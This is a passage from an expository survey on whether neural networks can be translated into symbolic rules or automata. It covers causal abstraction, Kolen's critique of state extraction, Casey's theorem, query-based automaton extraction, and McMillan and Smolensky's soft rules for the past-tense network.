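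No other set of plain if-then rules about the inputs is shorter. A rule that covers a case with exactly 11 inputs on must require all 11. If it left one out, it would still apply with that input off, when only 10 are on and the unit is off. Each rule therefore covers at most one of these cases, and there are 352,716 such cases, so any set needs at least that many rules.

If the language includes "at least n of", a single line can state the majority rule. Plain if-then rules can also express it with far fewer rules if they can define new terms. For example, at least 4 of the first 9 inputs are on if at least 4 of the first 8 are on, or if at least 3 of the first 8 are on and so is the ninth. Chaining such steps expresses the majority rule in 231 if-then rules, each with at most two conditions. The new terms do the same job as hidden units, and most of them, like "at least 4 of the first 9",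 are terms nobody would otherwise have thought to name.

Most of the possible functions of 21 inputs have no short description in any given language, because there are far more functions than short descriptions. A trained network is a special case because its weights already describe it, often much more briefly than a table would. A translation into rules is only worth having if people find it easier to use than the weights.

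After working out formal equivalences between several kinds of network and several kinds of logic, Odense (2019) reached a similar view in the thesis *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*. Odense argues that networks and symbolic systems differ mainly in complexity, and that a symbolic system equivalent to a network may be no easier to interpret. Odense also searched for n-of-m rules in every layer of a variety of deep networks, using a setting that controlled how complex the rules could be. In general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Even those rules referred to hidden units, so Odense still needed pictures of what the units responded to.

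### Lists of regions

Networks with numerical inputs have no finite truth table, but many have a finite exact description of another kind. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, passes on its total input if that is positive and otherwise gives 0. Here is a network with one such unit:

y = x1 + x2 − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Two rules describe the network exactly for all numbers. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, then y = x1 + x2; otherwise, y = 2 − x1 − x2. When each input is 0 or 1, this is the function "one or the other but not both".

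In larger networks of this type, the output also follows one linear formula as long as the same units stay active, so N units give at most 2ᴺ regions with one formula each. How many of these regions occur depends on the inputs. With two inputs and a single layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and N lines divide a plane into at most 1 + N(N + 1)/2 regions, or 5,051 for 100 units. If there are 100 inputs and each of the 100 units takes a different one, all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations occur, which is about 10³⁰ regions. Yet that network only adds up 100 terms, and a short formula describes it completely, so the length of the list can greatly exaggerate how complicated a network is.

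### Matching the inner process

These rules concern only a network's outputs, and they would be just as exact for any other network that computed the same function. Causal abstraction is the current formal account of when an algorithm also describes the steps between input and output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the internals of networks. The paper starts from the observation that people already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have its weights, but lack an account they can understand. Causal abstraction is meant to establish when a simpler algorithm is a faithful account of the network.

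The definition uses two translations. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network, such as forcing some units to take certain values, into an intervention on the algorithm. The match is exact if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

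One of their examples is a network that computes "A and B" for two inputs that are either 0 or 1. The algorithm keeps A and B in separate variables, adds them, and answers yes if the sum is 2. The network has two hidden units, which hold the same information rotated by 20 degrees (the numbers here are rounded):

unit 1 = 0.94 × A + 0.34 × B

unit 2 = −0.34 × A + 0.94 × B

The network outputs yes if 1.28 × unit 1 + 0.60 × unit 2 equals 2. To test the match, we run the algorithm on A = 1 and B = 0, but set its second variable to the value it would have for A = 0 and B = 1. Both variables are now 1, so the algorithm outputs yes. The last two rows of the table show two attempts to make the same change in the network.

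| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | no |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 1 | no |
| First case, with unit 2 copied from the second | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.77 | no |
| First case, with B copied after undoing the rotation | 1.28 | 0.60 | 2 | yes |

Copying unit 2 fails because each unit carries part of A and part of B. The second attempt rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, copies the coordinate for B, and rotates them forward again. This gives the right answer for every pair of inputs. The algorithm therefore describes the network's inner process exactly, although neither unit stands for A or B.

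The rotation also shows where the network stores each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement alone would not show this. For this reason, researchers often require a constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the algorithm has its own block of units or coordinates.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a trained network in advance, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one by adjusting it until such swaps produce the algorithm's outputs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on a puzzle about two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not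 map the steps of the obvious algorithm onto sets of the network's units, but they could after a rotation.

### When any map is allowed

The same article contains a small circuit that shows how the test can go wrong. The obvious algorithm for the puzzle has two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the first two objects match, B2 is 1 if the last two match, and the answer is yes if B1 and B2 are equal. The circuit instead calculates the answer from all four objects in one step and stores it in D2. It also stores in D1 whether the first two objects match, but nothing else in the circuit uses D1.

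Let B1 be D1, and let B2 be 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 otherwise. These definitions lose no information, and they give B1 and B2 the right values for every input. For example, if the first two objects match and the last two don't, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0 and the answer is no.

If we set B1 to 0 in the algorithm, B1 and B2 become equal and the answer changes to yes. In the circuit, changing D1 alone would not change the answer. But the test requires us to keep B2 at 0 while we change B1, so with D1 at 0, D2 must become 1. D2 holds the answer, so the answer changes to yes. The circuit passes the test even though it never uses the variable we meant to change.

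Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If a network solves a task, then under fairly weak assumptions it can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm for that task. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and different inputs must always produce different activations in every layer. Each layer must also be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

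The result is less surprising than it sounds. If the activations identify the input completely, a sufficiently complicated map can itself run the algorithm on that input and then select new activations that produce the same output.

The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. They tested Pythia language models on a task that involves naming which of two people receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. When the map was a flexible neural network, the algorithm matched even untrained models, whose weights were random, with 100% accuracy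 at every size. With a rotation as the map, the algorithm came close to a perfect match with the largest model only after that model was fully trained.

The results on the four-object puzzle were similar. With rotations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which would suggest that the intermediate variables are in earlier layers. With flexible maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables are. Flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

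Researchers who allow only rotations may miss information that a network encodes differently, but if they allow every map, a perfect match is meaningless. Sutter and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose a limit in between. They were inclined to trust the rotations, whose scores rose along with the language model's performance, but said they could not justify this intuition formally.

### Prediction on new inputs

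The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised this problem. They argued that if any mapping from physical states to program states is allowed, then ordinary objects run programs that nobody would say they run. A common reply was that an object runs a program only if its parts also have the right causes and effects. Geiger and colleagues point out that the 2025 theorem strengthens the old argument, because it applies even when the mapping gets the causes and effects right.

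They accept the conclusion in a minimal sense. If some map matches a network to an algorithm, the network implements the algorithm, since an experimenter can use the map to control the network. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, and seldom want an explanation for a fixed list of answers.

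Suppose a child solves the four-object puzzle with shapes and faces. If the child really compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results, we can expect the same method to work with arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. A map built separately for each familiar case would give us no reason to expect this.

The best evidence for this reply comes from the language-model experiments, where Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map had low accuracy on sentences with names that were not in its training data. So at least some of the trivial matches fail a test that a useful explanation should pass. But the reply makes faithfulness depend on which new inputs people care about. Geiger and colleagues accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

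### Spurious matches with linear maps

Allowing only linear maps, which can stretch and slant the coordinates as well as rotate them, doesn't solve the problem either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added unit that has no outgoing connections. The unit is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman. Another direction in the model's activations controls whether the verb is "is" or "are".

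In this example, g is the inert unit and v is the verb direction. Negative values of v produce "is" and positive values produce "are". For a sentence that begins "The man next to the counter", both g and v are −1. A linear map can describe this state with the coordinates g and v − g, which are −1 and 0. If we change g to +1 and keep v − g at 0, v must become +1, and the model continues with "are". This is the same trick as in the circuit. A researcher who looked only at the swaps might wrongly conclude that the model uses plural verbs for women.

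Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

A more worrying case came from Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, because researchers had seriously proposed the algorithm being tested. The algorithm adds two-digit numbers using a variable for carrying the one. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the carry variable from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not reliably make this change, but a slightly more flexible linear map could.

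However, when the researchers deleted the two directions found with the map, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Deleting two random directions left accuracy at 99.12% on average. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use those two directions to add, though it isn't proof, because networks sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

### Questions with a definite answer

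Asking whether a network can be translated exactly into rules is worthwhile only after specifying what the rules may refer to, how long they may be, and which inputs they must cover. Aizawa's syntactic argument shows that exact rules exist for some networks, but it doesn't limit their length.

For the party-membership network, we could ask whether some set of ten or fewer n-of-m rules about the 16 votes matches its output on all 65,536 possible records. Such a set might well not exist.

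A claim that rules describe a network's inner process also needs a limit on how activations may correspond to the terms in the rules. People who extract automata from recurrent networks make a similar choice when they decide how to group the network's states. Researchers should choose the permitted maps before they see the results, and test the map they find on kinds of input they didn't use to find it. They should also check whether deleting the activations the map picks out harms the behaviour the rules are supposed to explain.

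Smolensky's hypothesis concerns tractable descriptions in everyday concepts, so neither a truth table with millions of rows nor a program that simulates the network is evidence against it. A short, exact set of rules in everyday concepts would be a counterexample, but only if it came from a network that models human intuition.

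## Whether extracted states belong to the network or to the observer

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and feeds the activations of some of its hidden units back in with the next symbol. These activations are the network's state, and they contain all the information it keeps about earlier symbols. From about 1989, researchers described such networks as machines that move between a few states. To do this, they had to decide which activations to count as the same state. The computer scientist John Kolen argued that the resulting machines could reflect this decision more than they reflected the networks.

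### Finite automata

A finite automaton consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends. The automaton below starts in state A and accepts every string of 0s and 1s that doesn't contain three 0s in a row.

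| State | What the string contains so far | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no 0 at the end | B | A | yes |
| B | one 0 at the end | C | A | yes |
| C | two 0s at the end | D | A | yes |
| D | three 0s in a row somewhere | D | D | no |

Given 10010, the automaton moves through A, B, C and A to B, and accepts.

In this field, a language is a set of strings, and it is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings. Many automata can accept the same language, but merging all the states that accept the same continuations leaves a unique smallest one, the minimal automaton.

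### Dividing a network's states into boxes

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how good such automata are when extracted from trained networks. They generated a random automaton with ten states, used it to label strings of 0s and 1s, and trained networks with eight state units to reproduce the labels. They trained 25 networks on each of five training sets, which contained between 50 and 1,000 strings.

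Omlin and Giles divided each unit's activation range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of possible states into q⁸ boxes, or 6,561 if q is 3. Starting from the network's initial state, their program feeds in a 0 and a 1 and records the box that each leads to. Every new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the program continues from there until it finds no new boxes. If several sets of activations land in the same box, the program follows only the first to arrive. A box is accepting if the output unit is above 0.5 there. A standard procedure then reduces the automaton to its minimal form.

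Different values of q can give different automata. Omlin and Giles extracted three automata from one network, with q equal to 3, 6 and 8, and all three classified every training string correctly. They chose between such candidates by starting with q = 2 and increasing it until they found an automaton that agreed with the training strings. In their experiments, this automaton also had the fewest states of the candidates. The table compares its average errors with those of the networks.

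| Training strings | Network, strings up to 15 symbols | Automaton, strings up to 15 symbols | Network, strings of 1,000 symbols | Automaton, strings of 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.84% | 0.01% | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 700 | 1.63% | 0.10% | 7.68% | 0.92% |
| 300 | 9.74% | 3.21% | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | 38.09% | 38.19% | 47.47% | 37.38% |
| 50 | 57.96% | 39.53% | 60.24% | 41.70% |

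The extracted automata were nearly always more accurate than the networks they came from, and with 1,000 training strings they were almost perfect. But the error rates compare each with the original ten-state automaton, so they measure accuracy rather than fidelity. If the networks were wrong on 4.59% of the long strings and the extracted automata on 0.02%, the two must have disagreed on between 4.57% and 4.61% of them. The extracted automata describe the language better than the networks do, so they misdescribe what the networks do with those strings.

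Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' errors to an internal version of the automaton that becomes less stable as strings get longer. On this account, the extracted automaton describes what the network would do if its states didn't drift, much as Ohm's law describes the competence of Smolensky's circuit model. However, they chose q using the training strings and the number of states, and they wanted the automaton closest to the unknown language, which may not be the one closest to the network.

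### A network that pulls nearby states apart

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* begins with the textbook definition of a state in automata theory, under which two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Treating nearby activations as one state ignores this definition and can go badly wrong if the network moves them far apart.

Kolen gives the example of a network with three state units and a single output, which is A when the first unit's activation is below zero and B otherwise. He started the network from 1,000 states within a ball of radius 0.01. After one step the ball had stretched in one direction, and by the seventh step the states lay on both sides of the output threshold. After 17 steps they were spreading out along a sheet. By 50 steps they covered the whole attractor, the set of states the network ends up in wherever it starts. This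 sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the features of chaos.

Smaller boxes only delay the problem. One of Kolen's simpler examples takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. A box 0.001 wide doubles in width at every step and covers the entire range after ten steps, since 2¹⁰ × 0.001 is about 1.02. A box half as wide takes one more step.

A program that follows one set of activations from each box would record a single next state and miss the others. If it recorded every move, the automaton would be nondeterministic, meaning the same state and input could lead to several next states, even though the network itself is deterministic. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

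The example proves that dividing states into boxes can produce an illusory automaton. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Kolen chose the weights himself and never trained the network to recognise anything.

### A dot on a spinning wheel

Kolen's second objection would apply even without chaos. In Kolen's example, a white dot is on a wheel that turns at a steady speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" when the dot is in the right half and "l" when it is in the left. If the wheel turns once every ten looks, the record is rrrrrlllll, repeated. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. The two runs always differ in length by at most one, because the dot spends equal time in each half.

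Pooling the sentences from wheels of many speeds gives a language in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. No finite automaton accepts exactly this language, because it would need a separate state for every possible number of r's. A machine with a stack (a pile from which it can remove only the top item) can recognise it by adding an item for each r and removing one for each l. Linguists call the languages that stack machines can recognise context-free.

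If the observer instead divides the circle into thirds and writes "r", "c" or "l", the same wheel gives strings such as rrrrccclll, in which the lengths of all three runs must match to within one. A stack is no longer enough, because checking the c's against the r's empties it and leaves nothing to compare with the l's. This language belongs to a more powerful class, the context-sensitive languages. The dot moves exactly as it did before, so the difference in class must come from how the observer divided the circle. Kolen concludes that "the researcher's bias" makes a system with continuous states equivalent to a finite automaton.

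A wheel with a single fixed speed produces at most three different sentences with two regions and at most seven with three regions, so a finite automaton could list them all. The higher classes appear only when the observer pools sentences from many wheels, including arbitrarily slow ones. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, also describe a single device whose speed drifts chaotically and which produces the same two patterns. They call the result the observers' paradox. The paradox goes further than Putnam's and Searle's argument about programs because the observer also chooses the class of machine. Since the brain is a physical system, they see no point in asking which class its behaviour belongs to before specifying an observer.

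For trained networks, the argument is weaker than it looks. A network that recognises strings has an output unit, and its designers fix the threshold for "accept" before training, whereas nobody has specified in advance what counts as a dot's answer. Two people who use the same input symbols and the same threshold must agree about which strings the network accepts, and therefore about the class of that language. They can still choose different ways to group the network's intermediate activations.

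Kolen concedes that an engineer who trains a network only to obtain a finite automaton, and then throws the network away, need not care how the network really worked. Omlin and Giles's results are best read in this way. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) describes a method with the same purpose. It uses the hidden states of trained recurrent networks to construct transducers, which are automata that turn one string into another. The result is a symbolic system that works well in its own right.

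### Clusters before any training

Researchers could reply to Kolen that activations in trained networks tend to form clusters, which often match the states of the automaton that generated the training strings. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, tested this evidence on the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists had used to study how people pick up rules without noticing. He ran every Reber string of up to eight symbols through a network with two state units and random weights. The network's states clustered well, grouped by the last two symbols of the string. Because those two symbols are enough to identify the current state of this grammar, the clusters matched the automaton without any training.

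For example, a network with a single unit might halve its activation when it reads a 0, and halve it and then add 0.5 when it reads a 1. Wherever the activation starts between 0 and 1, the last symbol determines which half of that range it ends up in, and the last two symbols determine which quarter. After "01", it is between 0.5 and 0.75. Most recurrent networks squash their activations in a similar way, so their states fall into groups according to the most recent symbols, whatever the task is.

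Clusters alone are therefore poor evidence of what a network has learned. They would be better evidence if the language depended on the distant past, as the set of strings with an even number of 1s does. The halving unit can't separate even from odd with any fixed set of intervals, because changing a symbol far back in the string barely changes the unit's activation.

### Casey's theorem

Mike Casey proved that under some conditions the states really are in the network. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, showed that a recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the minimal automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* spells out what this involves. Each state of the automaton has its own region of activations, and the regions don't overlap. If X is the region for one state and Y the region for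 the state that follows it on a certain symbol, then

f(X) ⊆ Y

where f is the network's move on that symbol. In other words, the symbol takes every point of X into Y. Kolen's chaotic network breaks this condition, because it scatters the points of a small region over the whole attractor.

The theorem applies to robust computation. Maass and Orponen summarise the conditions in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. Noise may move the network's state by up to some fixed distance at every step, and the output must still be right every time. This noise can include an ordinary computer's rounding errors, which Tiňo, Horne and colleagues mention in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*.

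The regions must exist if the network is to answer correctly. Suppose two strings require different answers after some continuation. If both could lead the network to the same activations, it would give the same answer for both, and one answer would be wrong. The two strings must therefore lead to separate sets of activations, and the minimal automaton has a separate state for each of them for the same reason. Noise gives each set some thickness, because every point the noise can reach must also lead to the right answers. Small enough boxes can therefore separate the regions, so a fine enough partition into boxes will find the automaton.

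These regions don't depend on an observer's taste. They group activations by the answers that follow from them, which is the definition of a state that Kolen himself said every extraction method should respect. The theorem also connects matching outputs with matching inner process, because a recurrent network has to carry its memory forward in its activations. If it matches an automaton reliably on all strings, its activations must mirror the automaton's states. (They may still do so in a complicated way, and the theorem leaves open how the network computes each move.)

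Casey also showed, as a corollary, that recurrent networks with noisy states can recognise only regular languages. For example, if a network has a single unit with activations between 0 and 1, and noise can shift its activation by up to 0.01 in either direction, then strings the network must treat differently have to lead to activations more than 0.02 apart. The unit can therefore distinguish at most 50 groups of strings, so an automaton with 50 states can recognise the same language.

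The published proof of the corollary was faulty. According to Maass and Orponen, it assumed that a closed, bounded space can hold only finitely many separate regions that each have some thickness. They gave a counterexample with the infinite sequence of intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, which all fit between 0 and 1 without touching. They also noted that the proof used an argument that assumed the language was regular. They proved the corollary by a different method, which also covers networks that are right only with a probability above one half. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, accepted that the proof was technically incorrect, restated the underlying theorem in more general terms, and repaired the proof. The correction concerns only the corollary, so it does not affect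 the claim that networks mirror the minimal automaton.

The kind of noise also affects which languages a network can recognise. Maass and Orponen showed that for every regular language, some recurrent network can recognise it perfectly as long as the noise stays below a certain limit. But Maass and Sontag proved that with Gaussian noise, which is occasionally very large, a network can't reliably recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0, because the noise eventually erases its memory of the first symbol.

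### Which trained networks meet the condition

Kolen and Casey don't contradict each other, because Casey's theorem applies only to networks that reliably perform a finite-state computation. Those networks contain the automaton's states, but other networks may still yield an automaton when an observer divides their activations into boxes. In practice, it matters which kind of network training produces.

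Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, found a way to check whether extracted states belong to the network. They first divide the network's states into those it accepts and those it rejects, as its output unit does. If a symbol takes some points of a region into one region and some into another, they split the original region, and they repeat this until no more splits are necessary. They proved that if the splitting ends, the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. If the network's language isn't regular, the splitting should go on forever.

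In practice they had to round the activations to a grid, which guarantees that the process ends. They therefore ran it on a coarse grid and a fine one and compared the number of states in the largest automaton. Their networks had two state units and 17 parameters and were trained on seven standard test languages, all regular. The two grid columns below describe the networks just after they learned the training strings.

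| Language | Minimal automaton | 200 × 200 grid | 500 × 500 grid | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 | still not regular |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 | still not regular |
| 4 | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 | – |
| 6 | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 | still not regular |

Only the first and fifth networks appeared to be finite-state as soon as they had learned their training strings. The fourth and sixth did later, and the other three still did not after 10,000 passes through the data. Comparing grids isn't a formal proof, as Blair and Pollack say, but the differences are large.

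The fourth language consists of strings without three 0s in a row. After 371 passes the network had learned its training strings, yet the fine grid gave automata of up to 2,564 states. The next pass moved the weights a total distance of only 0.004, and the splitting then stopped at the third round with the four states in the first table above. A four-state automaton extracted before that pass would have been simpler than the network it described, but after the pass the same automaton was almost certainly an exact description.

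Kolen's random network showed that a network can have clusters without having learned anything. The fifth network shows that a network can also be finite-state without visible clusters. Its activations look like scattered points, yet the method found an automaton with seven states.

The early rounds gave some sound rules even for the second network, which never became regular. Blair and Pollack could tell from these rules, for example, that the network rejects every string that ends in 1. They also questioned whether an extracted automaton is always the better description, since 17 numbers are about as compact as a small automaton. These experiments support Kolen more than Casey about the trained networks of the time, though the networks were tiny and each training set was sparse enough to be consistent with many languages.

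### Extraction by queries

Later work used the network's outputs to determine how many states to extract. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by asking a teacher whether given strings belong to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If it is not, the teacher must supply a string that the automaton misclassifies.

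Running the trained network answers the first kind of question. For the second, Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough division of the network's states, which at first puts everything in one region. When the two classify a string differently, they run the string through the network. If the automaton was wrong, they return the string to L* as a counterexample; otherwise the division was too coarse, and they split a region. Every state in the final automaton is therefore there because some actual input shows that it is needed. The boxes that Omlin and Giles used do not guarantee this.

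On the seven test languages, Weiss and colleagues recovered the correct automaton from every network in under two seconds. They also trained networks on random automata, some with ten states and a three-letter alphabet, and in 36 of 54 experiments the extracted automaton had exactly the same language as the original. When they instead extracted automata by dividing each unit's range in two, the process hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata often had over 60,000 states. Those automata were often over 99% accurate on the strings they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every set of activations had its own state.

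The method was as informative when it failed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the queries showed that it wrongly accepted "25.net". After 178 seconds, L* produced an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could describe this network.

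Another network had learned to recognise balanced brackets, which no finite automaton can do to unlimited depth. Each automaton that L* proposed was correct up to a certain depth of nesting, and each counterexample added one level until the 400-second limit was reached. The size of the automaton therefore did depend on how long the observer let the method run, as Kolen would have expected. The method can also stop too early, because an automaton can agree with the rough division without agreeing with the network. In one experiment it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

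### Transformers and a known answer

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are a harder case because Casey's argument doesn't apply to them. A transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols whenever it makes a prediction, so it doesn't have to store what it needs from them in a single state. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* describes the success of attempts to infer automata from transformers as mixed.

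In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested the idea on sequences from a known process, which moves at random between four hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits one of six symbols at each step. In the easy version each state mostly has its own symbols, and in the hard version the symbols reveal very little about the state. X trained small transformers on these sequences until their predictions were nearly as good as possible, sorted their activations into four clusters, and counted the moves between clusters. The table shows how far the frequencies of these moves were from the true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

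| Version | Trained | Untrained | Trained, with cluster labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, the clusters recovered the process fairly well, but they did almost as well in a transformer that had never been trained. Kolen had found the same thing in recurrent networks in 1994. Training made a clear difference only in the medium version.

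X also replaced the activations at one point in a sequence with activations from another sequence. In the easy version, a replacement from a different cluster changed the model's prediction 27 times as much as one from the same cluster, and in the medium version 11 times as much. The clusters in those versions therefore group activations that lead to similar predictions. In the hard version, all the changes were tiny, and setting the model's activation to the average of the right cluster worked no better than using the average of a wrong one. X also helped the method considerably by giving it the number of states to look for and using the true states to label the clusters.

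The failure in the hard version may be due to how little information the symbols carry about the hidden state. The best a predictor can then do is track the probability of each of the four states, and those probabilities vary smoothly. A model can therefore predict a four-state process about as well as possible without having four distinct regions of activity to extract.

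## Whether approximate rules can explain a network

Smolensky also tried to describe an actual network with rules in 1988, the year he published hypothesis 8. In *Analyzing a connectionist model as a system of soft rules*, McMillan and Smolensky (1988) took the past-tense network that Prince and Pinker had criticised and rebuilt it from eleven parts, one for each class of verb. The rebuilt version came close to the original but did not match it.

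### Eleven soft rules for the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland's network has 460 input units for the verb's stem, 460 output units for its past tense and no hidden units. Each unit stands for one three-sound feature, such as "a vowel with a back sound before it and a front sound after it". The single vowel in "came" switches on 16 units. The network's knowledge is a matrix of 211,600 weights (460 × 460).

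Bybee and Slobin had sorted English verbs into eight irregular classes and three regular ones. One class contains verbs like "beat" and "cut", which don't change in the past tense. McMillan and Smolensky trained a separate matrix for each class and called each matrix a soft rule.

They did this in two ways. In the first, they trained each matrix only on the verbs in its own class. Unlike an if-then rule, such a matrix has no condition that determines when it applies, so it still produces output for a verb from another class, usually features that are common in its own class. In the second, they also trained each matrix to send every output unit a total of zero for every verb outside its class. The matrix then contributes nothing for those verbs, much like a rule whose condition isn't met.

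McMillan and Smolensky also combined the matrices in two ways: by adding them up, and by finding the weighted sum closest to the original network's weights. Adding should work if each matrix gives totals of zero for verbs outside its class. For the verb "cut", each output unit would then receive its total from the matrix for unchanging verbs plus zero from each of the other ten, so the sum would give the same correct answer as that matrix alone.

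They scored the results with a measure called feature match. It is 1 minus the share of correct features that the network leaves off, minus the share of incorrect features that it switches on. A network that leaves every feature off scores 0. One that misses 10% of the correct features and switches on 3% of the incorrect ones scores .87. At scores between .50 and .60, the correct past tense is usually a stronger candidate than the alternatives, but often only slightly. Above about .65, it starts to be clearly stronger.

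The original network scored .95.

| Training of the matrices | Each matrix on its own class (average) | Combination fitted to the original's weights | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own class only | .97 | .62 or .54 | .54 or .62 |
| Silent outside own class | .98 | .52 | .87 |

The first row gives alternatives because the two scores are reversed between the paper's table and its text. Both are poor either way.

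The silent matrices averaged .98 separately, but their sum scored .87, probably in part because of leakage. McMillan and Smolensky counted any total within 850 of zero as silent, because training generally failed to settle with a much stricter limit. They say 850 isn't large compared with a typical total in this network, but the totals from ten matrices could add up to as much as 8,500.

### Close weights and close behaviour

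The score of .52 is the most instructive result. The fitting procedure could have chosen the simple sum, so the sum's weights must be at least as far from the original's as the fitted combination's weights are. Yet the simple sum performed far better.

Suppose, for example, that a unit has two inputs that are always on together in the training verbs, and that the unit comes on when its total input exceeds 0.5.

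| Weights | Change in each weight | Total when both inputs are on | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −2 (original) | – | 1 | on |
| −2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | on |
| 2.6 and −2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | off |

The second set of weights is far from the original but behaves identically on every training verb, while the third is close to the original but behaves differently. The general reason, according to McMillan and Smolensky, is that infinitely many matrices do the same job on these verbs, training finds just one of them, and their fitting procedure compared only weights, never responses. The second set can still behave differently from the original on a new verb. If the verb switches on only the first input, the unit with the original weights turns on and the unit with the second set stays off.

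A rule's closeness to a network's weights is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their outputs. Alexander and Mozer found that some units' weights were close to those of an ideal rule, but this guarantees matching answers only if the units' net inputs stay far from their thresholds.

The .87 has a different limitation, which is that McMillan and Smolensky trained the eleven matrices separately instead of extracting them from the original network. They showed that a rule-like system can do nearly the same job, but not that the original network contains one. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into eleven parts that add up to it, just as 10 is both 3 + 7 and 6 + 4.

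If we subtract the matrix for unchanging verbs from the original network and only verbs like "cut" go wrong, that doesn't show that the network contained the rule. The matrix produces almost no output for other verbs, so subtracting it would barely affect them however the network worked.

McMillan and Smolensky list four "approximately equivalent" ways to view the network's knowledge, ranging from no rules to eleven rules applied in parallel. Their scores give no basis for choosing between these views, because they measure how accurately each system produces the correct past tenses of the training verbs, not how faithfully the sum of the rules reproduces the original network. The soft rules also aren't symbolic. Each is another matrix of 211,600 weights, and the only readable part is the name of the verb class, which came from linguistics. McMillan and Smolensky called the work the barest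 beginning and wanted to extend it to networks with hidden units and to classes found automatically.

### The case against calling an approximation an explanation

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a second model that mimics a network usually doesn't explain it. She starts from the claim that the second model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the network completely, we could use it instead of the network.

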